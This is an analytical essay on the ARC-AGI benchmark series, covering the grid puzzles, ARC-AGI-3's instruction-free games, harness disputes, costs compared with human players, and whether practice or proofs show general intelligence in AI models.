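### Grid puzzles and the unknown denominator

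ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has three or four worked examples, in which an input grid turns into an output grid. The test-taker has three tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to slide each block until it hits a wall. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to an earlier one doesn't help.

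To keep priors equal, Chollet limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire very early. It includes the idea that objects hold together and persist, simple counting and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words, so knowing English is no advantage. Everyone gets the same few worked examples, which keeps experience equal too.

These tests work best when the evaluator knows a system's built-in knowledge and training data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned only from the benchmark's roughly 1,000 puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and solved 44 percent of the public evaluation set. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and wrote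 core knowledge into their program by hand, so anyone can read its priors. It solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, for $0.000035 each.

Two models that each solve 90 percent of the puzzles tie on a leaderboard, even if one practised on a thousand similar puzzles and the other on ten million. The first has a much higher ratio of skill to experience. Vakde's network could even have a higher ratio than a chatbot that scores twice as much. Nobody outside the chatbot's company can check, because only relevant information counts as experience and outsiders don't know how much of the chatbot's training was relevant. A large language model is trained on much of the internet, and its developer rarely publishes a list of the data.

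*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) gives an example where some of the extra information is visible. ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games instead of the grid puzzles in earlier versions. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scored 96.42 on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had produced. The official score is based on the number of moves, so a player with a manual gets the same credit as one who works out the game alone in the same number of moves.

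### From GPT-3 to o3

For years, language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Chollet said scores had risen from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. In his August 2024 keynote, he gave a range of 5 to 21 percent for language models. *Deep Learning with Python* estimates that a typical reader would score above 95 percent. It also estimates that developers scaled up their basic models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, which raised scores by roughly 10 percentage points. Chollet took this as evidence that more training alone wouldn't produce fluid intelligence.

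Systems that adapted to each puzzle did better. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent, according to ARC Prize (2024). All the top entries used test-time adaptation. They either trained further on each puzzle during the test or searched through many candidate solutions, written as reasoning in words or as short programs that they could check against the puzzle's examples.

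OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent in December 2024 within ARC Prize's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet's textbook puts the cost at about $200 per puzzle for the first score and over $20,000 for the second. He criticized the expense and noted that o3 showed signs of fluid intelligence but still failed many puzzles that people found easy. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose, but they gave o3 much more experience than the few examples in each test puzzle.

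Chollet says in the textbook that ARC-AGI-1 was close to a yes-or-no test, in which a system without fluid intelligence would score near zero and one with any would score very high. The competition entries that scored 55.5 percent don't fit that description well, though they are consistent with his definition, which makes intelligence a matter of degree.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzle format but made the puzzles harder to solve by brute-force search. ARC Prize checked that at least two people had solved every puzzle, although the average tester got only about 60 percent right. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that the startup Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 percent at $30 per puzzle. Less than a year later, several models scored above 90 percent.

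### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests whether a system can find out what it needs to know. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. This is much closer to Chollet's image of finding a path through future situations than the earlier grid puzzles were.

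A model's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for puzzle-solving ability, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. If that median is 40, a model that finishes in 40 actions or fewer gets full marks for the level, and a model that takes 100 gets less. A score of 100 percent means the model finished every level in no more actions than the human baseline. Each action gives the player one new observation, so counting actions measures the experience a system uses after the game begins, but not what it learned beforehand.

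At launch, the best verified score was 0.51 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78 percent in July, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, three companies had models above 97 percent.

Those later scores depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard scores from the foundation's December results. GPT-6's standard score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

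| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best result | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 (Astra on ARC-AGI-3) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | not given |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 (Astra on ARC-AGI-3) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 62.7% |

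OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the poor results to the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair. It now reports results from both setups.

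The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent through the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best standard score. The article is right that comparing 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent mixes two different tests. However, the adapter is the fairer setup for comparing models with people, because it gives the model no information about the games and stops it from losing what it has already worked out. The human players also kept their thoughts between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the large gaps in the last column show that models still differ in how well they choose what to write down.

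### Fewer moves, higher bills

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would stay ahead on action efficiency even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

The comparison somewhat favors the model. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish but not to save moves. A model can also consider many moves before making one, and the score doesn't count that work. Still, the human baseline includes only people who finished a level, which makes it harder to beat, and a system that finishes in half as many moves as that baseline is not succeeding by random trial and error.

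Astra's notes are further evidence of this. It described the games in its own shorthand, with symbols for objects, rules and planned moves. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a sequence of changes to two mechanisms in the game. This looks like what Chollet calls program-centric abstraction, which he says in his textbook deep learning has almost no ability to produce. He could answer that Astra is more than a fixed network retrieving what it learned, since it gathers information and revises its model during the game. That answer would defend the narrower claim in his textbook, but not the broader one in the keynote.

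Astra's 99.9 percent run on ARC-AGI-3 cost roughly ten times as much per game as human players did, or more. The run cost $18,817 in total. According to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the semi-private set used for the run has at most 110 games, and each cost at least $171. Human players cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus if they completed it.

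ARC Prize also calculated that running the players' brains on electricity would cost 0.067 cents per game. Comparing this with a commercial price for computing overstates the difference, because the commercial price also has to cover chips and buildings.

Lowering the reasoning effort didn't reliably save money either. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,098 at maximum effort, but 38.6 percent for $48,090 at medium effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost against score because the foundation considers the efficient use of resources part of intelligence, although Chollet's 2019 formula doesn't include it.

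Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before publication. The post calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that the model is AGI, and it notes that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

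### Practising for the test

Chollet's argument about chess can also apply to ARC-AGI. If developers can train a model on enough similar puzzles, a high score may show skill at one kind of puzzle rather than a general ability to learn. He writes in the textbook that nobody can practise for ARC-AGI, "at least in theory".

Developers seem to have prepared their models for the ARC tests. Test software gives a model the grids as numbers and doesn't say which colour each number represents. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's findings, reports that models still used the correct colours in their reasoning. They had probably learned the code from ARC puzzles in their training data. This shows that the format was familiar, but not that they had seen the answers to the test puzzles. The Decoder suggests in the title of its article, *The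 ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), that developers optimised for the benchmark.

ARC Prize relies on hidden test sets, and ARC Prize (2026) says that this makes ARC-AGI-3 impossible to memorize. Hidden games prevent developers from copying answers, but developers can still build thousands of similar games and train on those. This training could help on the hidden games, just as someone who has practised on a hundred crosswords will do better on the next one.

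The competition results have the same weakness, because a system designed for ARC-AGI-2 contains a lot of its designer's understanding of the puzzles. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85 percent. The results do rule out some explanations for the high scores. Faisal notes that all the winning systems can run offline, so none of them needs to consult one of the big companies' models during the test. A separate model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, so the puzzles don't require a giant model.

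Chollet's other reply is to keep changing the test. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A critic could repeat McCorduck's old complaint that this is moving the goalposts. Changing the test is reasonable as long as ordinary people can pass each new version. If the next one requires ideas that most people couldn't come up with, it will no longer measure the gap between machines and an average person, which was the purpose of the series.

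Scores from the day a new version of the test comes out measure generalization better than scores from a year later, because developers haven't had time to practise on it. The models of March 2026 did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. Some of that failure may have come from the harness, the software that connects the models to the test, so first-day testing needs a setup that lets models remember their own reasoning.

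### Proofs and a board game

Faisal reports that ARC Prize, in its December results, also pointed to evidence from outside puzzles: two mathematical proofs from 2026. OpenAI used AI to produce one for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. In the other, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. ARC Prize said that both proofs drew on abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration.

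These results are strong evidence against Chollet's 2024 claim that language models only reapply memorized programs. No training set contained the proofs, because nobody had found them before. If the models recombined techniques from their training data, that would be a reason to credit them with intelligence, because Chollet himself describes intelligence as recombining familiar pieces to deal with something new. The claim may still have been true of the models he was discussing then.

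The proofs are weak evidence about efficiency. A model that has read most of published mathematics starts with far more information than any mathematician, and a proof doesn't show how much computing or how many failed attempts went into it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize interprets the proofs to mean that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Success in mathematics also needn't carry over to other tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with simple games at about the time it was solving a longstanding problem. Its harness explains part of that difficulty but not all of it, because its scores only tripled when OpenAI changed the settings.

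Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, comes closer to measuring efficiency by testing how much models learn from playing a board game, Earthborne Rangers. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, gaining almost as much as people do. Measuring improvement partly makes up for not knowing how much relevant experience a model already had, because anything it had read about the game should raise its first score as well as its last. But a model that has read about many similar games may still know better what to learn from each attempt.
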